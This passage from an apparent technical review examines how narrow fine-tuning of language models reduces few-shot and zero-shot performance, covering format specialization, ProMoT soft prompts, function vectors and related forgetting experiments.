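This matters for the comparison between GP and IP. Demonstrations already showed the original model that a short answer was wanted, so fine-tuning could raise the zero-shot score by teaching brevity but had less room to raise the few-shot score in the same way. Some of the gap in the averages could come from this alone. Separating the benchmarks shows how much remains. These are averages over the 12 main cases:

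| Benchmark | Mean 0-shot change | Mean 5-shot change | Cases where the 5-shot change was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −6.9 | −14.5 | 12 of 12 |
| CommonsenseQA | −12.6 | −22.4 | 11 of 12 |
| Alpaca | +3.1 | −2.7 | 12 of 12 |
| Object Count | +2.3 | −3.2 | 8 of 12 |

On Alpaca and Object Count, the zero-shot score rose on average, and answer length may well account for much of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results. But the gap is larger on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which are multiple-choice tests that give no partial credit, so shorter answers don't fully explain the extra few-shot loss.

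Results for the second set of sequences are less uniform. On HellaSwag, Mistral lost 40.0 points zero-shot and 37.9 few-shot after the second generation sequence, and 16.3 points zero-shot and 12.1 few-shot after the second mixed sequence. In both cases the loss was slightly smaller with demonstrations, whereas it is usually larger. The average loss across benchmarks was still larger few-shot because of the other three benchmarks.

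### Which differences survive sampling error

Jiang and colleagues confirm in an appendix that they cut every general test set to 190 questions. The upper estimate of the standard error therefore applies, which is 3.6 points for an average change in the few-shot gain. A single case needs a gap of about 7 points to be clearly distinct from zero. Three of the 12 gaps are well above that (15.1, 9.5 and 9.4 points), four are close to it, and five are below it. The threshold is conservative, so some of the smaller gaps are probably real too.

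On individual benchmarks, the threshold is about 14 points, and only five of the 48 gaps reach it. The largest is 24 points, for Llama-2-7B on HellaSwag. Its five-shot score there fell from 112 correct answers to 46, a drop of more than seven standard errors.

The agreement across all 12 cases is stronger evidence than most of the single gaps, but weaker than 12 independent results would be, because all three cases for a model start from the same original scores. If Mistral happened to do unusually well in its original few-shot run, all three of its gaps would look too large. Allowing for this, the average gap of about 7 points has a standard error of roughly 2, provided the errors for the four models are independent. Chance in which questions were in the tests is therefore unlikely to explain the overall gap.

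The wording of the training instruction is another source of chance, besides the choice of questions. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Prompt Matters* that rewording it can change forgetting a great deal. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat and newer Qwen3 models on pairs of SuperNI tasks, using either the original instruction for the second task or one of 20 paraphrases of similar length. The wording made almost no difference to the score on the second task. But on one sequence with Llama-2-7B-chat, scores on the first task ranged from 65% below the score under the original instruction to 91% above it, and both extremes came from paraphrases of the same request to summarize an Amazon review.

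Jiang and colleagues report one result for each model and sequence, using one instruction per task. Another wording might have changed GP and IP considerably, and the gap between them would also change unless both shifted by the same amount.

### Task type, model and stage of training

Jiang and colleagues conclude that generation tasks cause more forgetting than classification tasks. Averaged over the four models, the summarization sequence lowered GP by 6.1 points and IP by 12.7, compared with 2.0 and 9.7 for the sentiment sequence. Llama-2-7B is an exception, since sentiment training lowered both of its scores the most.

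The gap between the two measures hardly depends on task type. It averages 7.7 points after sentiment training, 6.6 after summarization and 7.2 after the mixed sequence. If the gap came only from teaching a model to answer with a label, we would expect it to be much smaller after summarization, where the training answers are sentences.

Losses can also differ more between sequences of the same type than between types, and a more varied sequence doesn't reliably protect a model. The second classification sequence covered question answering, ethical judgements and text matching as well as sentiment, and Llama-2-7B lost only 1.0 point of IP after it, compared with 19.6 after the first sequence, which was on sentiment. The second generation sequence was also more varied than the first, but Llama-2-7B lost 21.5 points of IP after it, compared with 9.5 after the first. Its five-shot HellaSwag score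 ended at 17.9%, which is below chance, so some of its answers were probably not valid options.

Results also differ by model. Llama-2-13B lost 7.3 points of IP on average, about half as much as Llama-2-7B, which is consistent with Harmon and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less during instruction tuning. Llama-3-8B, the newest of the four models and the one with the highest initial scores, had the smallest gap, at 3.9 points on average. This small gap was not a sign of robustness, because the model lost 8.7 points of GP, more than any other, which brought the drop in its zero-shot score closer to the drop in its few-shot score.

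Scores don't decline steadily during a sequence of tasks, either. On the summarization sequence, Llama-2-7B's Object Count score fell to 67% of its original level after the second task, had risen to 122% two tasks later, and finished at 146%. Llama-3-8B finished the same sequence at 73%.

The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores can also open and close during fine-tuning. While Llama-2-7B was learning the third summarization task, its five-shot CommonsenseQA score fell faster than its zero-shot score, but it had recovered by the end of the fifth. The final losses were 15.3 points few-shot and 17.9 zero-shot. This was the only one of the 12 CommonsenseQA comparisons in which the few-shot loss was smaller, and a test after the third task would have suggested that it was larger. Jiang and colleagues link these changes to changes in function vectors, the sums of attention-head activations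 that represent the task a model is carrying out.

### An earlier experiment on five tasks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one task at a time and tested it on data that differed from the training data to varying degrees. They used two generation tasks, which were summarizing articles and writing a question to fit a given answer. They also used three classification tasks, which were sentiment, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The training sets had 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples.

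Yang and colleagues ran three kinds of test. For a model trained to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, an in-domain test used other BBC articles. An out-of-domain test asked for longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, or for titles of scientific papers. A cross-task test used a different kind of task, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. They scored the generation tasks with Rouge-L. For the classification tasks, they compared the likelihoods the model assigned to the permitted labels, so it wasn't penalized for using the wrong format.

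In the in-domain tests, the fine-tuned models mostly scored higher without demonstrations than the original model did with them. Sentiment was the exception, probably because Llama-2 was already good at it. Demonstrations generally improved the original model's scores, and adding more tended to help further. The fine-tuned models gained little from demonstrations and often did worse with them. Yang and colleagues infer that enough fine-tuning reduces a model's ability to benefit from examples. But in-domain tests can't establish this, because a model that has already learned a task from thousands of examples may have little to gain from four more examples.

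In the out-of-domain tests, which are more informative, the fine-tuned models were worse than the original at writing summaries and questions, regardless of how many demonstrations the prompt included. They did better than the original on paraphrases and inference. On sentiment they at best matched it, and their scores varied more with the number of demonstrations. Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers more easily because the set of possible answers stays the same, while a summary in a new domain can look quite different from those in the training data.

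The cross-task results depended heavily on the combination of training task and test task. Training on summaries markedly improved natural language inference, while training on Amazon reviews made it worse. Models trained on any classification task scored close to zero on the two generation tasks, even with examples in the prompt, and mostly wrote labels from their training task instead of a summary or a question.

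The wording of the prompts was partly responsible. Every training prompt began with the same three hash signs, which may have led the models to treat any prompt that began this way as their trained task. When Yang and colleagues switched to prompts phrased as ordinary sentences, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries, but it still failed to write questions.

These effects may be partly due to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. It was 0.002, 20 times the main rate that Jiang and colleagues used. A lower rate might have left more of the original model intact. The few-shot gain also can't be calculated for the cross-task generation tests, because Yang and colleagues ran those only with demonstrations. The original model could hardly do the tasks without them.

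### Putting demonstrations into the training prompts

If ordinary fine-tuning makes models worse at using demonstrations, including demonstrations in the training prompts might prevent this. Yang and colleagues tried this by putting one or two solved examples before each of 2,000 training inputs.

Fine-tuning with demonstrations worked fairly well for the generation tasks. Scores on the trained task stayed the same or rose slightly, and out-of-domain scores were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. A summarization model trained with one demonstration beat the original Llama-2 at writing titles for papers. On science questions, a model trained with two demonstrations did better than the ordinarily fine-tuned model but worse than the original. A model trained on question writing with demonstrations also outperformed both the original and the ordinarily fine-tuned version on other tasks, namely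 paraphrase detection and inference.

Yang and colleagues suggest that demonstrations let the model lean on what it already knows, so its weights need to change less. They measured the average change per weight:

| Trained task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With demonstrations | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question writing | 0.0000854 | 0.0000795 | 7% |
| Summarization | 0.0001000 | 0.0000803 | 20% |

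The differences are in the right direction, but two pairs of models are too few to show that smaller changes caused the better scores.

For the classification tasks, the method mostly failed. The models did worse on their trained task than after ordinary fine-tuning, and their training loss stayed higher. Out of domain, they generally beat the original model but not the ordinarily fine-tuned one. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models learned to copy a label from the demonstrations, which contained all the possible answers, and so paid less attention to the text being classified. The method still helped these models on generation tasks, where they wrote classification labels less often.

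In the generation experiments, Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with and without demonstrations and reported whichever score was best. The results therefore show that training with demonstrations produced a better model, but not whether it restored the few-shot score.

A larger, newer experiment had more success with short-answer tasks. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 models of three sizes separately on each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Most tasks had only 150 training examples. They compared three approaches: prompting with demonstrations but no fine-tuning, fine-tuning without demonstrations, and both fine-tuning and testing on prompts with demonstrations.

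| Approach | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Both | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

The combination also scored about 3 to 7 points higher than the better of the other two approaches on 11 other language tasks. Bornschein and colleagues chose the learning rate for each task from values between 0.0001 and 0.0003 and repeated each experiment five times. The contrast with the classification results for Llama-2 suggests that the earlier failure may have been due to optimization, a possibility Yang and colleagues raised themselves.

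These tests cover only the trained tasks. They show that fine-tuned models can still make good use of demonstrations if the training included them. The Llama-2 results are more relevant to whether this carries over to held-out tasks.

### Newer models

Direct comparisons on newer models are scarce. Thede and colleagues surveyed 13 earlier studies of forgetting and found that only five covered in-context learning, even though they defined the term broadly. Lee and colleagues found the same divergence in an MMLU experiment with a Qwen2.5 model, where full fine-tuning raised zero-shot accuracy but lowered few-shot accuracy.

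Pasquali, Barros and colleagues (2026) adopted GP and IP in *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* to test a new way of choosing LoRA's starting values. But their GP averages HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Alpaca, while their IP also includes Object Count, so the difference between the two no longer measures the few-shot gain. In the scores Jiang and colleagues published, the original Mistral model has a gain of 13.2 points over four benchmarks. Dropping Object Count from GP but keeping it in IP shrinks the difference to 1.2 points.

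Another approach is to use a test that a model can't solve without examples. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) built one called Copain in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*. A prompt might contain three short lists of numbers, each followed by its largest member, and then a fourth list with nothing after it. With no instruction, the model has to work out the rule from the examples. In other versions, the answer is the smallest or median number, the only even or odd number, or the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet.

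They used it to study continued pretraining, which is much broader than narrow fine-tuning. They trained four models on billions of words of Basque text, either alone or with English making up a fifth of the data. These are the Copain scores:

| Model | Before | After Basque only | After Basque and English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7 | 20.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.2 | 29.4 | 47.8 |
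| Gemma 2 9B | 51.9 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | 41.2 | 42.0 |

Picking an item from each list at random would score about 31%, so Llama 2 7B ended up below chance. Its score fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps and then partly recovered. Its predictions of Basque text improved about as smoothly as those of the version also trained on English, so they did not reveal the drop.

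Llama 3.1 8B's score did not fall. It already did much better on Basque exam questions than the Llama 2 models, so the new data may have disrupted it less. But Gemma 2 9B was about as good at Basque as Llama 3.1, and it lost 8 points. The Llama 3.1 result is the clearest sign that later training need not damage a model's use of demonstrations, but this training was different from narrow fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show what training on a thousand sentiment labels would do to the same model.

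Other recent experiments suggest that the modest GP losses in the main comparison may understate how much narrow training can weaken a model's handling of plain requests. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their original versions. Eight specialized in mathematics, eight in programming and three in estimating the nutrients in a meal. On average, the fine-tuned models scored 33.2 points lower on general capabilities. After training, one nutrition model answered "Hello, world!" with an estimate of its carbohydrate content. The three nutrition models recognized that a request had nothing to do with food 98.8% of the time before training and 22.6% of the time afterwards.

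Much of this loss comes from changes in the form of the answers. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three chat models trained on 9,600 factual questions. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' replies to general instructions had averaged about 340. After this training, the share of BIG-Bench Hard responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%.

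## How the trained task's output format spreads to other tasks

One explanation for lost few-shot performance is format specialization, in which a fine-tuned model answers every prompt in the output format of its trained task. Wang and colleagues proposed it in their work on two-stage fine-tuning, first posted in 2022. In one of their examples, an mT5 model answered "True" when it was supposed to summarize a news report. They use "format" to mean any features the training texts share, including language, typical length, punctuation and capitalization.

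### "True" and "False" as answers to trivia questions

Their main model was mT5 XXL, which has 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a set of about 2,500 pairs of texts, each labeled by whether the first implies the second. The training prompts contained no demonstrations, and every answer was "True" or "False".

During training, Wang and colleagues tested the model on TriviaQA with one demonstration in the prompt. After 300 steps, about eight passes through the data, 90% of its outputs were "True" or "False", even though the demonstration showed an ordinary question and answer. When they asked for German translations instead, the share passed 99% after 500 steps.

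They then ran eight held-out tasks with one demonstration each. The last column of this table gives the results for ProMoT, their proposed remedy.

| Task | Expected answer | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE | ProMoT on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (entailment) | True, False or Neither | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| WiC (word meaning) | True or False | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| TriviaQA | a few words | 17.6 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
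| WebQuestions | a few words | 9.7 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| English to German | a sentence | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| English to Romanian | a sentence | 1.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| XSum (news summaries) | a sentence | 6.4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| WikiLingua (summaries of how-to guides) | a short text | 4.6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Average | | 17.5 | 15.4 | 20.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning reduced six of the eight scores to nearly zero, but the average fell by only 2.1 points because CB, which has almost the same format as RTE, rose by 26.8 points and made up for most of the losses. The average of the other tasks without true-or-false answers fell from 7.3 to 0.03. The rise on CB also represents only 15 more correct answers on the 56-question development set that Wang and colleagues used.

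More demonstrations didn't help. With four in the prompt, the TriviaQA score fell from 19.0 to 0.1.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions whose answers are the letters A to D, it scored zero on both CB and WiC. Guessing between "True" and "False" would get about half of the WiC questions right, so a score of zero means that the model had stopped giving either answer. Unlike OpenbookQA, the trained task that raised the CB score has answers compatible with CB's.

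### Separating the format from the content

Wang and colleagues also wanted to know when the model learns the format. Each training step moves the weights according to a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise the error fastest. (Training moves the weights the opposite way.) They compared two gradients:

1. They took a batch of RTE inputs with the correct labels and computed the ordinary gradient, g.
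2. They shuffled the labels, so that each answer was still "True" or "False" but no longer depended on the texts. The gradient on these examples, g_format, can teach the format but not how to judge entailment.
3. They measured how closely the two gradients agreed:

cosine similarity = (g · g_format) / (‖g‖ ‖g_format‖)

4. They repeated the comparison at later points in training on the correct labels.

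A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. At the start, the similarity was close to 1, so correct labels moved the weights in almost the same direction as meaningless ones. The model was learning to output "True" or "False" before it learned when each answer was correct. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. Most of the drop came after step 300, when nearly all the TriviaQA outputs were already "True" or "False".

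This order makes sense because every example trains the model to use the two labels. The features that separate true cases from false ones vary between examples, so their contributions to the gradient partly cancel out within a batch.

The test has some limits. If the two labels are about equally common, shuffling leaves around half of the examples with their correct label, so g_format still reflects some content. This can't explain why the similarity fell, since it applies equally at the start and at step 400. The published values also cover only the last layer of the part of the model that generates the answer. Finally, the test shows that the model learned the format first, but not that this caused the other scores to collapse. To show that, Wang and colleagues needed to change how the model learned the format.

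### Putting the format into a removable prompt

ProMoT (prompt tuning with model tuning) uses a soft prompt, which is a series of trainable vectors (100 in the main experiments) placed before the input's word vectors. The trainable vectors don't have to correspond to actual words.

In the first stage, ProMoT freezes the model and trains only the soft prompt on the task. In the second, it freezes the soft prompt, keeps it attached to every input and trains the model's weights. Because the prompt already leads the model to answer in the right format, the weights need to change less to produce it. The user keeps the soft prompt for the trained task and removes it for tasks with other formats.

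ProMoT reached 92.8% accuracy on RTE, compared with 92.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the TriviaQA score did not change. The summarization scores rose slightly above the original model's, but both translation scores fell by about half or more.

Wang and colleagues also trained mT5 to translate English into French. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and ProMoT scored 41.3. On the eight held-out tasks, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average from 17.5 to 9.2, while ProMoT raised it to 18.9. Translation scores rose from 4.0 to 15.5 for German and from 1.8 to 18.5 for Romanian. Again, some scores fell despite the higher average, with the two summarization scores dropping from 6.4 to 1.5 and from 4.6 to 1.1.

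One sample output illustrates how a format can hide a skill. After ordinary training on French, the model was given a demonstration and asked to translate a sentence into German. It wrote a fluent French translation instead, because the output language had become part of the format.

A simpler alternative to ProMoT is to stop after the first stage. The model's weights never change, so removing the soft prompt restores the original model exactly. On RTE, the first stage alone reached 91.3% accuracy, and the second stage added only four correct answers out of 277. The second stage helped more on OpenbookQA, where it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 81.6%.

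### Which parts of the method matter

Several variants of the RTE experiment failed to prevent the collapse, although they were about as good at the trained task:

| Training method | RTE accuracy | TriviaQA, 1-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt and model trained together | 91.0 | 0.75 |
| Model trained with a fixed random soft prompt | 92.1 | 0.83 |
| Model trained with one text demonstration in each prompt | 91.0 | 0.03 |
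| ProMoT | 92.8 | 17.6 |
| ProMoT with one text demonstration in each prompt | 93.9 | 17.8 |

The random prompt failed, which shows that adding vectors to the input isn't enough. The vectors must contain information about the task before training changes the model's weights. Training the prompt and the model together also failed, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from having two stages.

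However, that comparison changes the soft prompt's training steps and learning rate as well as the order. The prompt trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 in the joint version, and for up to 5,000 steps at a rate of 0.2 in ProMoT. The jointly trained prompt may have learned too slowly to take up the format before the model did. The results support training the prompt first, but they don't rule out a joint method with a prompt that learns much faster.

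The text demonstration may have failed for a different reason. A soft prompt is removed when the user turns to another task, but the tests on held-out tasks also put a demonstration before the question. If the model had learned to answer "True" or "False" after a demonstration, those tests still contained the cue for that answer format.

Mixing tasks helped even without a soft prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning on RTE and French translation together, the model scored 15.8 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.15 after RTE alone. Training on two formats evidently made the model less likely to answer trivia questions in either one. It still scored below 1 on German translation and on XSum.

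### Whether the collapsed model still had the knowledge

ProMoT shows that mT5 can learn RTE without the collapse. Its TriviaQA score doesn't establish whether the collapsed model retained the knowledge to answer, because the two models have different weights. The same scores could result if ordinary fine-tuning left that knowledge intact and changed only the output format, or if it damaged knowledge that ProMoT protected.

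One sample output supports the first possibility. When Wang and colleagues asked the French-trained model where Harley-Davidson has its headquarters, it repeated the question, added "Milwaukee, Wisconsin" and went on repeating parts of the prompt. The model could still produce the answer, but exact-match scoring counts such a response as wrong. This is a single example, and it comes from the translation experiment rather than from RTE.

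A direct test would have to examine the collapsed model itself. One option is likelihood scoring, which compares only the permitted answers, but a gap between likelihood and generated scores wouldn't prove that format was the cause. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether products match a search query. Although more than 99.8% of the model's outputs were valid labels, its generated answers suggested that fine-tuning had made it more sensitive to the wording of instructions, while the likelihoods did not.

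Another option is to retrain the collapsed model briefly on the old task and see how much of its accuracy returns. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports such a test in a controlled setting. Training on a new task cut accuracy on the old one from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Recovery training brought it back to nearly 100%, and even a model that had finished training on the new task recovered to 96%. Accuracy would have stayed near zero after recovery training if the model had lost the facts in the test set.

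In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for this kind of loss. They pretrained a transformer on facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers all came from one part of the vocabulary. The model soon stopped recalling old facts with answers elsewhere in the vocabulary, then partly recovered them as training continued on the new facts alone. When the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, recall of the old facts declined slowly.

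They explain the sudden drop with a small model in which each fact's subject has an internal representation h. All subjects have some structure in common, and α measures how much. To a first approximation, training on the new facts moves the representation of every old fact at the same rate:

dh/dt = −α × (average gradient of the new facts' errors with respect to h)

If all the new answers lie in one region, their errors push in a common direction, which shifts every old fact toward that region but leaves the differences between the old facts largely intact. Even at the worst point of the collapse, the small model still ranked the correct answer to most old facts first among the answers from its own region. In a language model pretrained on ordinary text, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

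RTE has only two possible answers, which makes it an extreme case of concentrated answers, so the same mechanism could explain mT5's collapse. But Palit and colleagues studied the recall of facts, and nobody has shown that mT5's representations shifted in this way.

The speed of the collapse also suggests that much of the knowledge survived. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The time until the models stopped using the rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the internal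 representations decayed was proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that a model that answers "True" after a few hundred fine-tuning steps still retains most of its earlier knowledge. Wang and colleagues didn't try to recover that knowledge from mT5, so how much it retained is unknown.

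### The missing zero-shot scores

Wang and colleagues describe their results as a loss of in-context learning, but they tested the held-out tasks only with one or four demonstrations. Without zero-shot scores, readers cannot calculate the few-shot gain or tell whether few-shot scores fell more than zero-shot scores.

A model that answers every question with "True" would fail under either kind of prompt. If TriviaQA scores had started at 10 zero-shot and 17.6 few-shot, a complete collapse would have lowered the few-shot score by 7.6 points more, only because it started higher, and the gain from demonstrations would have shrunk to zero. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the gain for Llama-2-7B-chat was negative, which a complete collapse can't explain. Either the wrong format appeared more often when the prompt contained demonstrations, or something else was going wrong as well.

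### Later tests on decoder-only and chat models

The mT5 model uses one network to read the prompt and another to write the answer. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they use a single network for both. Wang and colleagues ran one experiment on such a model, training the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on French translation. Its TriviaQA score fell only from 44.7 to 37.1, so there was no general collapse, but its score for translation into German fell from 23.9 to 3.8. With ProMoT, the German score was 19.3.

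The clearest later test is by Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then changed the instructions so that the commands were the numbers 1 to 4. In a further test, the prompt still asked for numbers, but the game accepted only the old words. These are the success rates:

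| Model | Training prompts | Original commands | Numbers required | Numbers requested, old words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | fixed | 0.98 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen | varied | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Llama | fixed | 0.92 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama | varied | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

The models trained on fixed prompts still played well but ignored the new instructions. This shows that a model that scored zero still had the ability, which has not been shown for mT5. Training on varied prompts fixed the problem. These prompts assigned random words to the four moves in each example, so a model had to read the instructions to know which word to use.

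Format didn't explain all the results. In a card game where Lin and colleagues changed the values of the face cards, the Llama model again played by the old rules, but the Qwen model did badly under both the old and new rules. Both games are variations of the trained task rather than general benchmarks.

The nutrition models that Tang and colleagues trained on English meal descriptions show the same pattern in their output language. When the description was in another language and the prompt asked for an answer in that language, the original models complied 77.3% of the time and the fine-tuned models 1.9%. Yet the fine-tuned models estimated nutrients more accurately in these other languages, with an average error of 59.6 compared with 85.6 for the original models.

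An ordinary text prompt can sometimes replace ProMoT's soft prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and the test prompts did not, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The result also held for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

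Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers more predictable, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. That would also explain why the random soft prompt failed in the ProMoT experiments, since it didn't make "True" or "False" more predictable for mT5. In a related experiment on models trained to write insecure code, irrelevant instructions also failed to stop the unwanted behaviour from spreading.

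The share of a measured loss that comes from format varies between studies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports two sets of scores for fine-tuned models, one over all responses and one over only those that contained the answer line the prompt asked for. For one version of GPT-OSS, an openly available OpenAI model, excluding the other responses raised the mathematics score from 74.6 to 92.2 and the logic score from 25.2 to 36.5. The higher scores may be inflated, since a model may keep to the format more often on easy questions. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, format explained only some of the failures.

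Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *SEFE*, tried to separate loss of knowledge from loss of the right answer format in LLaVA-1.5, a chat model that also takes images. They trained it on eight tasks in sequence and measured how far accuracy on each had fallen by the end. To counter format specialization, they rewrote 20% of each task's examples in other answer styles, such as yes-or-no questions or short explanations. With full fine-tuning, final accuracy on the science questions was 3.0% without this change and 74.5% with it, so most of the loss on that task was evidently due to format.

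The change made less difference across all eight tasks, where the average loss with LoRA fell from 28.6 points to 20.3. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to forgotten knowledge, but some of it may still be format. One task requires the model to give the coordinates of an object in an image, which none of the added answer styles covered. Accuracy on that task rose only from about 1% to 7%.

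## How fine-tuning activates the wrong task inside the model

Format specialization describes a fine-tuned model's output rather than what has changed inside it. Jiang and colleagues examined their models' internal activations and concluded that narrow fine-tuning mostly leaves old abilities in place but makes the model use the wrong one. Their experiments show that part of a lost score can be recovered without retraining. It is less clear whether the model still has the abilities behind the rest of the lost score.

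### Inferring a task and carrying it out

Jiang and colleagues divide the work of answering a prompt into two steps. The model infers which task the prompt calls for, and then it carries out that task:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, task) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model might take the prompt to be asking for.

Suppose a model answers 80% of trivia questions correctly when it treats them as trivia, and none when it treats them as sentiment analysis. If it treats 90% of the questions as trivia, it scores 72%. Fine-tuning could cut this score to 8% by making the model treat only 10% of the questions as trivia. It could also cut the score to about 8% by damaging the trivia ability itself, so that the model gets only 9% right when it treats them as trivia. The benchmark score would be about the same in both cases, but a clearer prompt could help only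 the first model, which still has the ability.

The formula comes from a theory of in-context learning by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every document in the pretraining data has a hidden concept that shapes its text. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model has to infer the concept to predict the next word well, and it can do the same with a prompt. If the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the likeliest concept links names to nationalities, and the model continues with "Polish". Since concepts can vary continuously, Xie and colleagues write the sum as an integral:

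p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The theory also explains why more demonstrations should help. After n demonstrations, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is roughly its starting value times exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. When the demonstrations fit the right concept better, r is negative and the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially. If each demonstration is ten times as likely under the right concept, five demonstrations reduce that weight by a factor of 100,000.

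This works only if the demonstrations contain enough information to outweigh the oddness of the prompt. A real biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so a few-shot prompt looks unlike the text the model learned from. Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial documents with a simple statistical structure. They also trained small networks on such documents. These networks generally did better with more demonstrations, although in some settings they did better with none.

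### Extracting a function vector

Testing the two-step account requires a way to see which task a model has inferred. Jiang and colleagues used a method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). The method focuses on attention heads, the units within each attention layer that move information between tokens. Each head adds a vector to the model's running representation of the current token. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

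The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on few-shot prompts for one task, keep the prompts it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that they no longer show a consistent task. The model now usually gets the question wrong.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.
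4. Average the effects over many tasks, keep the heads with the largest ones, and add up those heads' average outputs for the task of interest.

The sum is the function vector θ for task T:

θ_T = Σ h̄ (over the chosen heads)

where h̄ is a head's average output from step 1. Jiang and colleagues kept ten heads in every model. Todd and colleagues kept ten for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J but 20 for Llama 2 7B and 50 for Llama 2 13B.

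Adding a function vector to the model's representation can make it do the task without demonstrations. Todd and colleagues tested this on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, using only the input word and no instruction. When they added the vector about a third of the way through the layers, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so a perfect substitute for the demonstrations would have scored 100%.

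The vectors had much less effect in late layers. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers computations in later layers that produce the answer, rather than containing the answer itself. This fits the idea that a model infers a task and then carries it out, with the two steps happening in at least partly different places. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) further supports this idea by distinguishing heads that help a model recognize the task from heads that help it find the correct answer. The task-recognition heads attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, while the others attend more to the question.

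### Vectors and scores change together

Jiang and colleagues extracted function vectors for their general tasks from each original model and again after every stage of fine-tuning, then measured the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors. The similarity usually fell and recovered along with the task score. For zero-shot HellaSwag during the summarization sequence, the squared correlation (R²) between score and similarity was 0.873.

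That figure comes from one sequence of five tasks, so it is based on at most six points. A broader comparison used 40 points for each benchmark, from different models, sequences and stages. It again showed a clear relationship for HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Alpaca, this time with five-shot scores, but none for Object Count, where Jiang and colleagues saw no consistent forgetting. Two simpler measures, the distance the weights had moved and the similarity of the last layer's activations, correlated much less closely with the scores.

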